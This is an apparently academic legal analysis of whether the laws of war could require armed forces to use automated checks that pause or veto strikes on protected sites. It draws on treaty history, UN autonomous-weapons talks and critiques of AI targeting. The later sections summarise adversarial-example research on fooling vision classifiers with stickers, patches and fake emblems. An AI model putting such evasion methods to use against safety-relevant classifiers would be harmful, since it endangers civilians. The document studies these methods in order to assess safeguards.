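The manual is not binding. Sassòli, who belonged to the expert group, and Quintin describe its rules on protecting civilians on the ground as the least common denominator of the experts' opinions, and they think experts from countries with major air forces had a problematic influence on it. Even with that influence, the group accepted in the second half of Rule 8 that guided weapons are sometimes compulsory, so the idea is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking by humanitarian groups.

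Later writers differ mostly in emphasis. Markham and Schmitt hold that commanders must use guided weapons when doing so is feasible and would spare civilians, but they reject any blanket duty, even one limited to cities, because the decision always depends on context. Quéguiner puts the duty more strongly, saying the law requires a state to use such systems as soon as it has them and using them is practically possible. All of them accept that a commander's choice of weapon can be unlawful even when the weapon itself is lawful. So the precedent gives commanders less freedom than the first sentence of Rule 8 suggests.

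### Whether a machine check is like a guided bomb

Rule 8 is about weapons. The manual defines a precision-guided weapon as one that an attacker can direct against a target using external guidance or the weapon's own guidance system. A program that vetoes a target does not fit that definition, so any comparison must depend on the reasons behind the rule.

The best reason for the first half is that guided bombs run out. Markham and Schmitt give the example of a commander who saves guided weapons for fighting he expects in a city next month, because they will spare more civilians there. Guidance also costs money for every bomb. When they wrote, a kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a guided one cost $22,000, so guiding 1,000 bombs cost $22 million.

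Unlike munitions, software isn't used up, so a commander can't claim to be saving a software check for a more important battle. Using the check on one strike doesn't prevent its use on later ones, and copying it for a second headquarters costs almost nothing.

The things that the software needs can still run out, however. Recent images come from satellites and drones that other units also want, and Markham and Schmitt count competing demands for surveillance among the considerations that can make a precaution unfeasible. Trained reviewers can run short too. A check inside a missile needs a sensor and a processor in every missile, and an attacker destroys both each time. So the answer depends on the kind of check:

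- A program that compares a target's coordinates with stored no-strike lists uses up almost nothing, so the second half of Rule 8 fits it well.
- A program that needs an hour of drone footage for each target is as scarce as the drones, and a commander may ration it.
- A check built into a missile's seeker is close to the original case of the guided bomb, and the first half fits it best.

Guided bombs and machine checks also prevent different mistakes. A guided bomb reduces the harm from misses, but it doesn't protect civilians when planners have chosen the wrong building. Markham and Schmitt recall that American aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan by mistake, and the weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. The error was in the targeting process, which is where a machine check would operate.

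Markham and Schmitt state a stricter rule for equipment that helps to identify targets. If a reasonable person in the attacker's position would consider surveillance equipment both helpful in identifying the target and feasible to use, "an attack not employing such capabilities would be unlawful." They had sensors and reconnaissance aircraft in mind, but their rule extends to software as readily as Schmitt's similar rule for autonomous weapons does. Defenders of the commander's freedom rely instead on the rule on bombs, which is the more convenient precedent for them. The rule on reconnaissance fits most machine checks better and leaves commanders less choice.

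Rule 8 does partly protect that choice, because its second half makes a weapon compulsory only where the attacker cannot comply without it. By analogy, planners would not have to run the check on the warehouse if they could learn as much by telephoning the aid organisation or sending someone to look. They would have to do one of these things, but could choose among equally good precautions. This is probably the most defensible version of the view that the law leaves the choice of tools to commanders.

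The law leaves commanders less choice of tools as the pace of a campaign rises. A staff that prepares five strikes a week can recheck each target by hand. At hundreds a day that is impossible, and a staff with no other way to catch outdated records must either run the automated check or slow down.

The precedent also has little bearing on vetoes, because a guided bomb goes where its crew sends it, and nobody in the debate was discussing a bomb that could override its crew. If the second half of Rule 8 applies to software, it supports a duty to run a check and take account of the result. A warning or a hold would satisfy that duty.

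### Cost, time and unequal armies

Governments that resist a duty to use precise technology have usually objected to the burden, and their simplest objection is the expense. Markham and Schmitt quote Yoram Dinstein, who directed the work on the Harvard manual, as saying that belligerents need not use expensive smart bombs "where cheaper 'dumb bombs' will do." But Sassòli and Quintin argue that once a commander has both weapons to choose from, money should not count in deciding what is feasible, although a limited stock may. Without that exception, they reason, a state with a few guided weapons would have to keep buying more to use in every attack, while a state with none would have no such duty. The law would then penalize the first state for its purchase and encourage the spread of weapons.

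The disagreement over money matters less for software, because each use costs so little. Most of the spending comes earlier, when a force builds the program, tests it and connects it to secure networks. The force must also keep paying to update the no-strike lists. If it stopped, the check would soon repeat its planners' mistakes, and the force could not claim that running it was a serious precaution.

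The argument from lost time is stronger, at least for targets that appear suddenly. Quéguiner accepts that attackers cannot follow their full procedures against these "emerging targets" and must make a faster analysis using criteria set in advance, but he insists that the faster procedure still leave room for practical precautions. According to a Human Rights Watch report he cites, American estimates of collateral damage in Iraq in 2003 generally worked well for strikes planned in advance, but there was no time to make them precise enough for emerging targets, and the bombing of those targets was often disproportionate.

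That history counts in favour of a fast machine check. Software can apply preset criteria within seconds, and it would help most in attacks where people have the least time. The delay comes from the human review after a hold. If a missile launcher will be gone in ten minutes and the reviewer needs fifteen, a commander has a good reason to set the check to warn rather than hold during that attack, but not to switch it off.

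Governments object most strongly on grounds of fairness. The laws of war are supposed to bind both sides equally, whoever started the war and whoever is richer. If a force must use the precise tools it has, an advanced air force will have to do things its opponent need not. Nathan Canestaro, whom Quéguiner quotes, thought it "illogical" to hold a handful of states with precision weapons to a higher standard. Dinstein called this an "inadmissible discriminatory bias", and noted that it could work either for or against the more developed states.

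Drawing on Schmitt, Quéguiner replies that the law's purpose is to protect civilians, and that people under attack should not lose protection because their own army is badly equipped. He adds that "feasible" is already a relative standard, which requires more of a force that can do more.

Sassòli and Quintin point out that precision also brings a legal advantage. An attacker with accurate weapons may lawfully strike some targets that a less accurate attacker must leave alone, because the expected harm to civilians is smaller. They consider the duty to use the weapons a slight disadvantage by comparison. A machine check gives the attacker less in return. It may settle a doubt in the attacker's favour, for instance by confirming that the warehouse holds no patients, but it mainly stops attacks. A rich state that complains of an unequal burden therefore has a somewhat better case against checks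 than against guided bombs, though Quéguiner's replies still seem to answer the complaint.

The burden also changes with experience. The British manual, as Sassòli and Quintin quote it, says that guided bombs have not made unguided ones unlawful, but that new technology changes the standards for choosing between them. Markham and Schmitt go a little further. They say that bombing as inaccurate as that of the Second World War would now count as indiscriminate, and that lawyers may one day say the same of all unguided bombs dropped from aircraft.

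Accidents can change which precautions the law requires faster than new technology does. Sassòli and Quintin use two cases to show that a failed precaution does not make a past attack unlawful but may oblige a force to change its practice. After a cluster bomb malfunctioned during an attack on an airfield in the Serbian city of Niš in May 1999, the White House quietly restricted the use of cluster bombs. The commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia criticised Eritrea for failing to prevent a repetition after an attack missed its planned targets. By the same reasoning, a commander may be free to do without a machine check at the start of a war but have less freedom to do so after three strikes based on outdated records.

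### Using a tool and buying one

Lawyers who favour a duty to use precise weapons do not argue that states must buy them. Quéguiner says that states need not acquire the most precise weapons available, even if they can afford them. Markham and Schmitt describe the battlefield as "come as you are". According to Quéguiner, Schmitt once considered basing a duty to own guided weapons on a share of national income or the defence budget, but doubted that states would accept a legal limit on their freedom to set budgets.

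Opponents of a duty to use guided weapons argued that it would discourage states from buying them and so slow their development, since a state with only cheap, unguided bombs could lawfully keep using those. Quéguiner replied that this was not a legal argument, and a poor prediction anyway, because states want precise weapons mainly for military reasons.

His prediction was right about guided bombs, but it is less reassuring about machine checks. Armies bought guided bombs because they destroy more targets with fewer aircraft. A check has some military value, since a missile that hits a clinic is wasted and mistaken strikes lose governments allies and public support. But those benefits are harder to put in a budget request, and an officer who has seen a check stop a lawful strike may not want one. A ministry that expected lawyers to make the check compulsory might order its missiles without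 it. The duty to use could therefore do less good than its supporters hope, though this doesn't show that it is legally mistaken.

Software also makes it harder to tell using a tool from acquiring one. A force plainly has a program that is installed at its headquarters, even if the staff have switched it off. It does not have a copy that the manufacturer has offered for free and nobody has accepted, and taking that copy would still be an acquisition. The difficult case is a program that runs at one command but not at another in the same army. Quéguiner's test is whether a system forms part of the *state's* arsenal, and this one does. But planners at the second command cannot run a program that nobody has sent them, and their own duty to verify extends only to using what they have or can get in time. If anyone is at fault, it is the state, for not making them a copy when that would take only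 an hour.

Such a duty to share would be modest, since it would not require a state to build anything and the usual objections about budgets would hardly apply. It would still go further than any of these lawyers has endorsed for weapons, because a state cannot supply a second air base with guided bombs by copying them.

### Treaties that require built-in safeguards

Defenders of the commander's choice also argue that when states want a safeguard inside a weapon, they write it into a treaty. Treaties have required such safeguards since 1907, often in technical detail, but none requires a machine check.

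A naval mine that explodes on contact can drift away from a battle and sink a fishing boat months later. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 therefore forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes as soon as they missed their target. States that did not yet own mines meeting these requirements promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. That promise stands out beside the later debate about acquisition because states expressly accepted a duty to improve their equipment.

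The mines protocol of 1996, to which the United States is a party, limits the failure rates of all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless they lie in a marked, fenced area that troops monitor. States could take up to nine years to make older mines comply.

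The protocol is less strict about scattered mines aimed at vehicles, which must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". So the drafters knew how to make a built-in safeguard depend on feasibility, and did so in one place but not in another.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The detection requirement comes closest to a machine check, since the submunition must sense a target before it attacks, but nothing requires it to recognize a hospital. The United States and Israel have not joined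 the treaty.

In each case the negotiators bargained over the device, and usually over how well it had to work or how long states had to adopt it. Article 57 sets no such terms for a machine check. On this argument, a lawyer who reads the word "feasible" as requiring one gives one side, without negotiation, what states normally have to negotiate for.

Quéguiner reads such treaties the other way. He says that rules on particular weapons only apply the existing duties of Additional Protocol I to those weapons. If so, the failure rates for mines specify what careful attackers should have been doing anyway, and the absence of a rule for some other device does not change the general duty. This cannot be literally true of the 1907 convention, which is seventy years older than the Protocol. Sassòli and Quintin avoid this problem by treating the general duty as older than its text in the Protocol.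 They cite the convention's article on protecting peaceful shipping as one of several early rules that imply attackers had to take precautions.

The 1996 protocol gives this reading some support. Besides limiting failure rates, it requires states to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from mines, and it lists the availability of alternatives among the circumstances to consider. Its drafters evidently thought that a technical rule could apply to a weapon without displacing the general duty.

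Both readings go too far. The technical rules do add something to the general duty, since nobody could work out from the word "feasible" that a mine must destroy itself in 30 days and not 40. But attackers may not ignore a precaution just because no technical rule requires it. No treaty requires a slow aircraft to inspect a suspicious convoy, yet NATO's planners in 1999 would have been badly at fault if they had kept bombing without sending one. The argument from silence succeeds against a rule that every weapon must contain a check, but it is much weaker against a duty to run an available check before a particular strike.

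The argument that the law leaves the choice of tools to commanders would be stronger if states had considered requiring machine vetoes and decided against it. They have come closest to discussing the subject in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the mines protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent thirty days of formal meetings on a draft, according to a United Nations transcript. In October 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a treaty and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

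The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result much as its title does.

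The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) does recommend built-in limits, though cautiously. It says that states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon contains a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself, so a weapon with a working off switch and no automatic mechanism would be enough. It also says that states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

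The draft uses "should" for all these measures but "prohibited" for weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, so the difference is probably deliberate. The expert group also describes its agreement as provisional until states have agreed on everything.

The text has kept changing, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version from June 2026. Campaigners think some of the changes have weakened it. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that drafters had deleted a call for the weapons' effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. According to the peace organisation WILPF, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" at the March 2026 session.

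The December text does not call for a weapon to recognize a protected building and break off its attack. It tells states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, which a machine check might help them do, but it leaves the method open. The text covers only autonomous weapons, so it excludes the warehouse strike, which people planned and ordered, and most of the other strikes a machine check would examine. The delegates therefore had little reason to discuss whether human planners must run such a check, and their silence is poor evidence that states have rejected the idea.

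At the review conference, Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies. This is an argument against a new treaty, but it also supports the view that the law could require machine vetoes. If general rules from 1977 can regulate weapons that had not yet been built, it is difficult to maintain that they cannot apply to a safeguard because it had not been built either.

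## The case against relying on unproven checks

Defenders of the commander's freedom think a duty to use machine checks would burden armed forces too heavily. Humanitarian groups and some legal scholars worry instead that armed forces already trust software too much. They write mostly about systems that propose targets, so some of their objections don't apply to a check that can only stop a strike. Other objections apply with little change, especially once planners start to treat the absence of a veto as proof that a target is safe to hit.

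Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, calls for a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have rules and guarantees in place. It covers software that supports decisions about force, including estimates of civilian harm, but not autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the campaign group Article 36 had asked for a halt to using AI-driven systems as a basis for recommending targets. Neither demand clearly covers a veto, because a veto is not a basis for an attack. But a program's report that it found no civilians near a target could easily become part of the basis for one.

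### Systems that nobody understands well enough

Human Rights Watch argues that planners can take precautions such as verifying a target or limiting the harm around it only if they can foresee how their tools will behave, which they learn from testing. AI systems are hard to test. Engineers struggle to apply formal methods, which prove mathematically what a program will do, to software whose outputs are probabilistic. Simulations and trials reveal only some of a system's behavior, and when nobody can explain an output, it is hard to trace an error to its source. Human Rights Watch concludes that using a poorly understood system "precludes compliance" with the law, even if a particular attack harms no civilians.

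This argument is persuasive about software that picks targets. Whether it applies to software used as a check depends on what else the planners did. Suppose they sent a drone to look at the warehouse and then ran a poorly understood program, which flagged no problem. The attack is as lawful as it would have been without the program. If they skipped the drone because the program flagged no problem, their only verification came from a tool they did not understand, and Human Rights Watch's conclusion follows. The argument therefore counts against using the check in place of other precautions, but has little force against using it in addition to them.

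The lack of proof that a check works does weaken the case for a legal duty to use it. That case depends on the check making mistaken attacks less likely, and if nobody knows whether it does, nobody can say that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An unproven warning might still be worth having because its drawbacks are so small, but an unproven absolute veto would block attacks without a defensible reason. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be a poor basis for testing a system meant for another, so a check proven among apartment blocks may still be unproven in a district of walled compounds.

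The Red Cross advisers Stewart and Hinds also warn that when one program's output feeds into another, a small error in the first can grow at each step. A check that takes its list of clinics from the same software that proposed the target provides little independent confirmation. Stewart and Hinds want users to compare any AI output with several other sources, which a force can do only if it still has them.

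### Judgements that belong to people

Article 36 describes international law as a framework "structured around human decision-making" and fears that automated targeting will undermine that framework. Human Rights Watch argues in more legal terms that the law requires people to judge whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm is excessive and which precautions are feasible, on the assumption that they have the training, information and time to do so.

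The usual example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated most residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose account Human Rights Watch cites, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the system proposed, often confirming only that the target was a man. Wolf cautions that the magazine's report may be inaccurate. If it is right, officers formally approved every target but exercised hardly any judgement.

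A machine check adds no names to a target list, so it cannot produce that result directly. A warning or a hold also fits the position of Stewart and Hinds, who write that AI should inform but "cannot displace human judgment" in decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk. They mention tools that recognize protective emblems or alert forces to civilians. An absolute veto fits less well, because a commander who is certain that the crescent on the roof is fake could not act on that judgement. But Stewart and Hinds want human judgement mainly for the sake of the people war harms, so it would be odd to use their principle against a device that spares the people at the target, unless sparing the target endangers others.

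The objection is much stronger against a check used to assess proportionality. Suppose software estimates civilian deaths and blocks any strike expected to cause more than ten. It would allow a strike expected to kill nine civilians to hit one rifleman, which would plainly be excessive. It might also block a strike expected to kill eleven when the target is a launcher about to fire on a crowded city. Whoever set the limit at ten made a legal judgement about both strikes without knowing the facts of either. Human Rights Watch fears that the standard of civilian protection will decline as states accept statistical outputs in place of legal assessment. A numerical threshold could have that effect by making every strike below it look approved. A check limited to factual questions, such as whether there is a clinic at the target coordinates, mostly avoids this problem.

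Article 36 also argues that people should be able to keep their personal data out of AI targeting systems. A program that counts mobile phones to estimate how many people are in a building needs such data, unlike one that looks for emblems on roofs. The same records could also help the force find targets.

### Speed

In 2025 British forces tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, at a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials gave AI much of the credit for the campaign's pace.

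Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, but argues that a force should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then offers as an excuse. If a force chose a method that leaves only two minutes for verification, it caused the shortage of time.

Stewart and Hinds think that staff come to understand a situation by working through it, and lose that understanding if a machine hands them a finished plan. They therefore disagree with enthusiasts who say that fast software frees time for careful thought at the end. Some information also can't be gathered quickly. Armed forces study the "pattern of life" around a target, which is who comes and goes and when, and nobody can watch a week of comings and goings in less than a week. At the warehouse, a picture from one morning can show patients queuing, but only days of watching would show that they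 all leave by six. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, the American commander said that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life.

A fast check cannot replace slower precautions, and it could make matters worse by reassuring commanders that they can safely attack more often. Suppose a staff carefully verifies 50 strikes a day and 1% of them are mistaken, or about one every two days. The staff then adopts a check that catches three quarters of mistakes and, relying on it, approves 500 hurried strikes a day, 4% of them mistaken. The check stops 15 of the 20 mistaken strikes, but the other five go ahead, ten times as many per day as before. Reporting only that the check prevents 15 mistakes a day would be accurate but would hide this increase.

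These objections are a reason to reject the check as a justification for the pace of strikes, but not to switch it off, since at 500 strikes a day the force would do even more harm without it. Human Rights Watch's argument in fact supports the case for a hold. A force may say it cannot spare fifteen minutes to review a held strike on a fixed building because it has hundreds more strikes to get through before nightfall, but it created that shortage of time itself.

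Governments can contest this because the definition of feasibility includes military considerations, and a fast campaign may shorten the war or overwhelm an enemy before it can fire back. That argument is reasonable for mobile launchers but much weaker for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow.

### Checking the checker

Wolf suggests how a force might meet some of these objections without giving up the software. He looks for precautions at each of the three stages of AI-supported targeting, including ones that do not depend on an alert human operator.

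In the first stage, *legal qualification*, planners decide what they may lawfully attack. Wolf sees little sign that armed forces use AI for this, so the ordinary precautions apply. If they started using it, they would have to ask how often it treats a class of civilians as lawful targets.

*Classification*, the sorting into targets and non-targets, comes next and usually relies on proxies. A proxy is a feature that tends to accompany whatever makes something a lawful target, in the way that a uniform accompanies membership of an army. Many weak proxies together can make a strong one. Wolf's precautions at this stage include:

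- measuring how often the software classes civilians as targets;
- choosing a combination of proxies that makes fewer such errors, even if it takes longer to compute;
- requiring a closer match before the software proposes a target;
- having an operator check some feature that the software has not used;
- having the operator look over the proposal and ask whether it seems right;
- choosing and training operators well, and giving them enough time and reasonable working hours.

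Requiring a closer match reduces military effectiveness. In one of Wolf's examples, anyone who shows every feature on the list is a target with 99% probability, but only half of the real targets show every feature. Requiring a full match therefore spares nearly all civilians but misses the other half of the targets. Accepting 90% of the features catches more real targets, but also more civilians.

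The last stage is *identification and location*, perhaps by matching a face or tracking a phone, though someone other than the target may be carrying the phone. The precautions are much the same as for classification: using better features, requiring a closer match and having a person check the result.

Wolf writes about software that proposes targets, but a machine check is a classifier too. It sorts planned strikes into those to stop and those to let through, and it also works from proxies, such as a crescent, ambulances and a queue. On Wolf's reading, the duty to verify also covers a check once planners rely on it, so they must do everything feasible to find out how often it misses a clinic.

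His other precautions also apply. The required closeness of the match still matters, but in reverse, because a check that stops strikes on a faint resemblance to a clinic will miss fewer clinics and raise more false alarms. An officer reviewing a held strike should look for evidence the software did not have, for instance by phoning the aid organisation, because looking at the same photograph again may only repeat the mistake. The check must also examine the place the weapon will actually hit. If the target file has the right name but the wrong coordinates, a program that looks up only the name will miss the error.

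This duty is also limited to what is feasible. Testing the software on a few hundred known clinics takes little effort, but repeating the test for every village might delay operations so much that the law would not require it.

### False emblems

Trials on photographs of sites that nobody has altered reveal little about how well the check would work against an enemy trying to fool it. The enemy might paint a red crescent on a weapons store to cause a false alarm, or alter the crescent on a real clinic so that the software misses it.

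Galliott and Scholz call the false emblem perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits. But that article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying their trust, so a crescent painted just to save a building fits better under Article 38, which forbids misuse of the emblem. It is illegal either way, but as Galliott and Scholz say, many fighters ignore the law. They offer practical answers. A force can ask the Red Cross whether it knows of the site, and a fake may then stand out. Emblems are meant to be conspicuous, so wide-area surveillance may pick up later attempts to fake one. Their rule that the weapon responds only to unexpected protected objects also helps, because the weapon then ignores a crescent that planners have already dismissed as fake.

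That rule does nothing about a fake emblem that appears after planners have loaded the target data. In a missile's last seconds, a new fake looks just like the emblem on a new clinic, so the weapon will turn away from both. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because an aircrew would face the same doubt, and Quéguiner would have them suspend the attack. The trick also works only until the planners hear of it, because they will then expect the emblem.

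Some deceptions would fool only the machine. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik imagines soldiers wearing patterned sunglasses that make software identify them as Red Cross staff, though any human would see soldiers. Another pattern might make a surveillance system register dozens of civilians around a military asset, so that an attack looks disproportionate. This could trigger a machine veto. Kwik leaves open whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine.

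An enemy might also want its opponent's software to miss a real hospital, since an army that bombs a hospital loses legitimacy. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines which side owes the attacker's duties when one side tricks the other's software into targeting civilians. In its main example, which is fictional, one side hands out toy turtles whose shells make the other side's automated guns mistake the villagers carrying them for riflemen. (Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did make a turtle that Google's software classified as a rifle.) Kwik argues that handing out the turtles for this purpose is itself an attack on civilians. By similar reasoning, a force that disguises a hospital's emblem so that its opponent will bomb the hospital may be attacking the patients. The opponent would still have to do everything feasible to verify the target.

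Galliott and Scholz are less worried about such sabotage. They point out that it can cause a disaster only if planners have already neglected the target's legal status. That is true, but the check is wanted mainly for strikes where planners have done so.

### The stop-sign experiments and what followed

The fear that software might miss a real emblem comes largely from experiments on road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The software they were testing misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving vehicle. Galliott and Scholz recognized that similar markings, which a person might take for weathering, could hide a red cross from software.

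They took comfort from a reply by Lu and colleagues (2017), *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The stickers had fooled a classifier, which only labels a picture already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, at changing distances and angles, and the same signs did not fool two standard detectors. Lu and colleagues saw no evidence at the time that any physical pattern could.

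*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which appeared in July 2018, describes altered stop signs that one detector missed in over 85% of laboratory frames and a second detector missed in 40.2% of outdoor frames. The reassurance was therefore already out of date when Galliott and Scholz published that winter, though they had called for further research.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the more practical criticism that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a tarpaulin will hide a red crescent from people and software alike, and many clinics never displayed an emblem. A check that looks only for emblems is therefore a poor one, even if no enemy ever tampers with it.

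Later tests on real products gave mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods of hiding traffic signs from them. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, the attack had no effect, but against certain functions an attack worked every time. They traced part of the cars' resistance to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so an attacker hiding a sign must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attacker faking one has to succeed only once. If a missile kept any detection of a red crescent in memory, however brief, real emblems would likewise be harder to hide from it, but false ones would fool it more easily.

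Most military checks would use images taken from aircraft or satellites, for which there is less evidence. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that printed patterns lowered a detector's confidence in real aerial footage of cars. They tested one older detector on a few vehicles and assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the software worked. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect in physical tests of printed patterns, but their results could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. All these experiments used vehicles or road signs, so it is still unknown how well a military check would recognize a tampered emblem on a hospital roof.

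Galliott and Scholz propose that states share code and training images, which they expect would help researchers find and repair the software's weaknesses. But sharing would also give an enemy the detailed knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed an attacker would have. States could share the images and keep their finished software secret, but that would protect them only in part, because Wang and colleagues successfully attacked cars whose software they had never seen.

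## How to show that a check reduces civilian harm

The case for a duty applies only to a check that has been shown to spare civilians. A program that recognizes clinics perfectly may still save nobody if planners already find the clinics without it, or if officers approve every strike it pauses. A fair test compares the same targeting process with and without the check, against similar targets and at a similar pace. Testers have to count missed cases and false alarms, time the delays, and watch for changes in people's behavior.

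Officers can rely on a check too much or too little. Devitt (2023) worries about layers of software that "nudge or coerce" operators into complying with an algorithm's assessment, and a planner who trusts the check to flag clinics may stop looking for them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him. If officers do the same with a check, it won't reduce civilian harm, however accurate it is.

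The harm a precaution prevents is easier to overlook than the harm it causes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes how forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of them hurt civilians. Civilian harm then rose overall, because the shots had been one of the only ways to warn people off. An air force could give up a useful check in the same way if it recorded every target it lost to a false alarm but not the mistakes the check had caught.

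### A worked example

In another example, a force again plans 1,000 strikes, 20 of them mistaken, but its check is slightly better and pauses 16 of the 20. It still pauses 49 (5%) of the 980 lawful strikes.

| | Paused | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strikes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Lawful strikes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

If an officer needs ten minutes to review each pause, the 65 reviews take about eleven staff hours, or roughly 41 minutes for each mistaken strike the check catches.

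Planners can also use the check's result to judge how likely a strike is to be mistaken. Overall, one strike in 50 is mistaken, compared with about one in four of those the check pauses and about one in 234 of those it lets through.

Catching the 16 mistakes protects civilians only if the reviewing officers then stop those strikes. If officers wrongly release four of the 16, the process prevents 12 mistakes, so a test has to measure the check and its reviewers together. Reviewing also gets harder when a force plans more carefully, because a larger share of the alarms are false. If a force made only two mistakes in 1,000 strikes, the same check would catch one or two of them and raise 50 false alarms. An officer who has found nothing wrong in thirty straight reviews may not look closely at the next strike.

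Eleven hours of review is very little in a planned campaign. The United States struck 1,000 targets on the opening day of its 2026 war with Iran, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026). At that pace, two officers could split the reviews in the example and each finish in under six hours. A force able to prepare a thousand strikes in a day can surely spare two officers. A ten-minute delay also seldom matters when the target is a building.

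Counting staff hours leaves out the targets that escape. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. His question is fair, so a proper test would record which of the 49 lawful strikes the force never got to carry out. But Deptula was criticizing rules of engagement and approval by a four-star general, which can delay a strike for much longer than ten minutes.

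Deptula also thinks that tools for checking civilian harm would not suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. Volume alone is a weak objection, because at 10,000 strikes a day, with the same error rates, the reviews would take about 108 hours of work a day, or 14 people working eight-hour shifts. His stronger objection is that the most valuable targets would be in deep bunkers away from civilians, where a check would have few mistakes to catch.

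In close combat, the ten minutes matter more than the eleven hours. A platoon under fire that asks for an air strike may not survive the wait, and the check would impose that wait on one lawful request in twenty. A hold is therefore often not feasible, though a warning that the pilot can read in seconds still is. Sometimes there is more time than people assume. Houston Cantwell, another retired general, told the magazine that he was escorting an Army convoy from the air in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. The fire was not hitting much, and he and his wingman decided not to bomb because civilians were nearby. A gunship arrived fifteen minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Only the people on the spot could judge that the convoy could wait, so it makes sense to let them choose between a warning and a hold.

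### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show the check *n* mistaken strikes and it catches every one. Its true miss rate, *p*, need not be zero, because a flawed check can have a lucky run. The chance of *n* catches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate that testers cannot rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

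The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty trials without a miss show only that the check misses fewer than about 10% of mistakes, and testers need 300 such trials to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If the check misses one case, they need about 475 trials to support the 1% claim.

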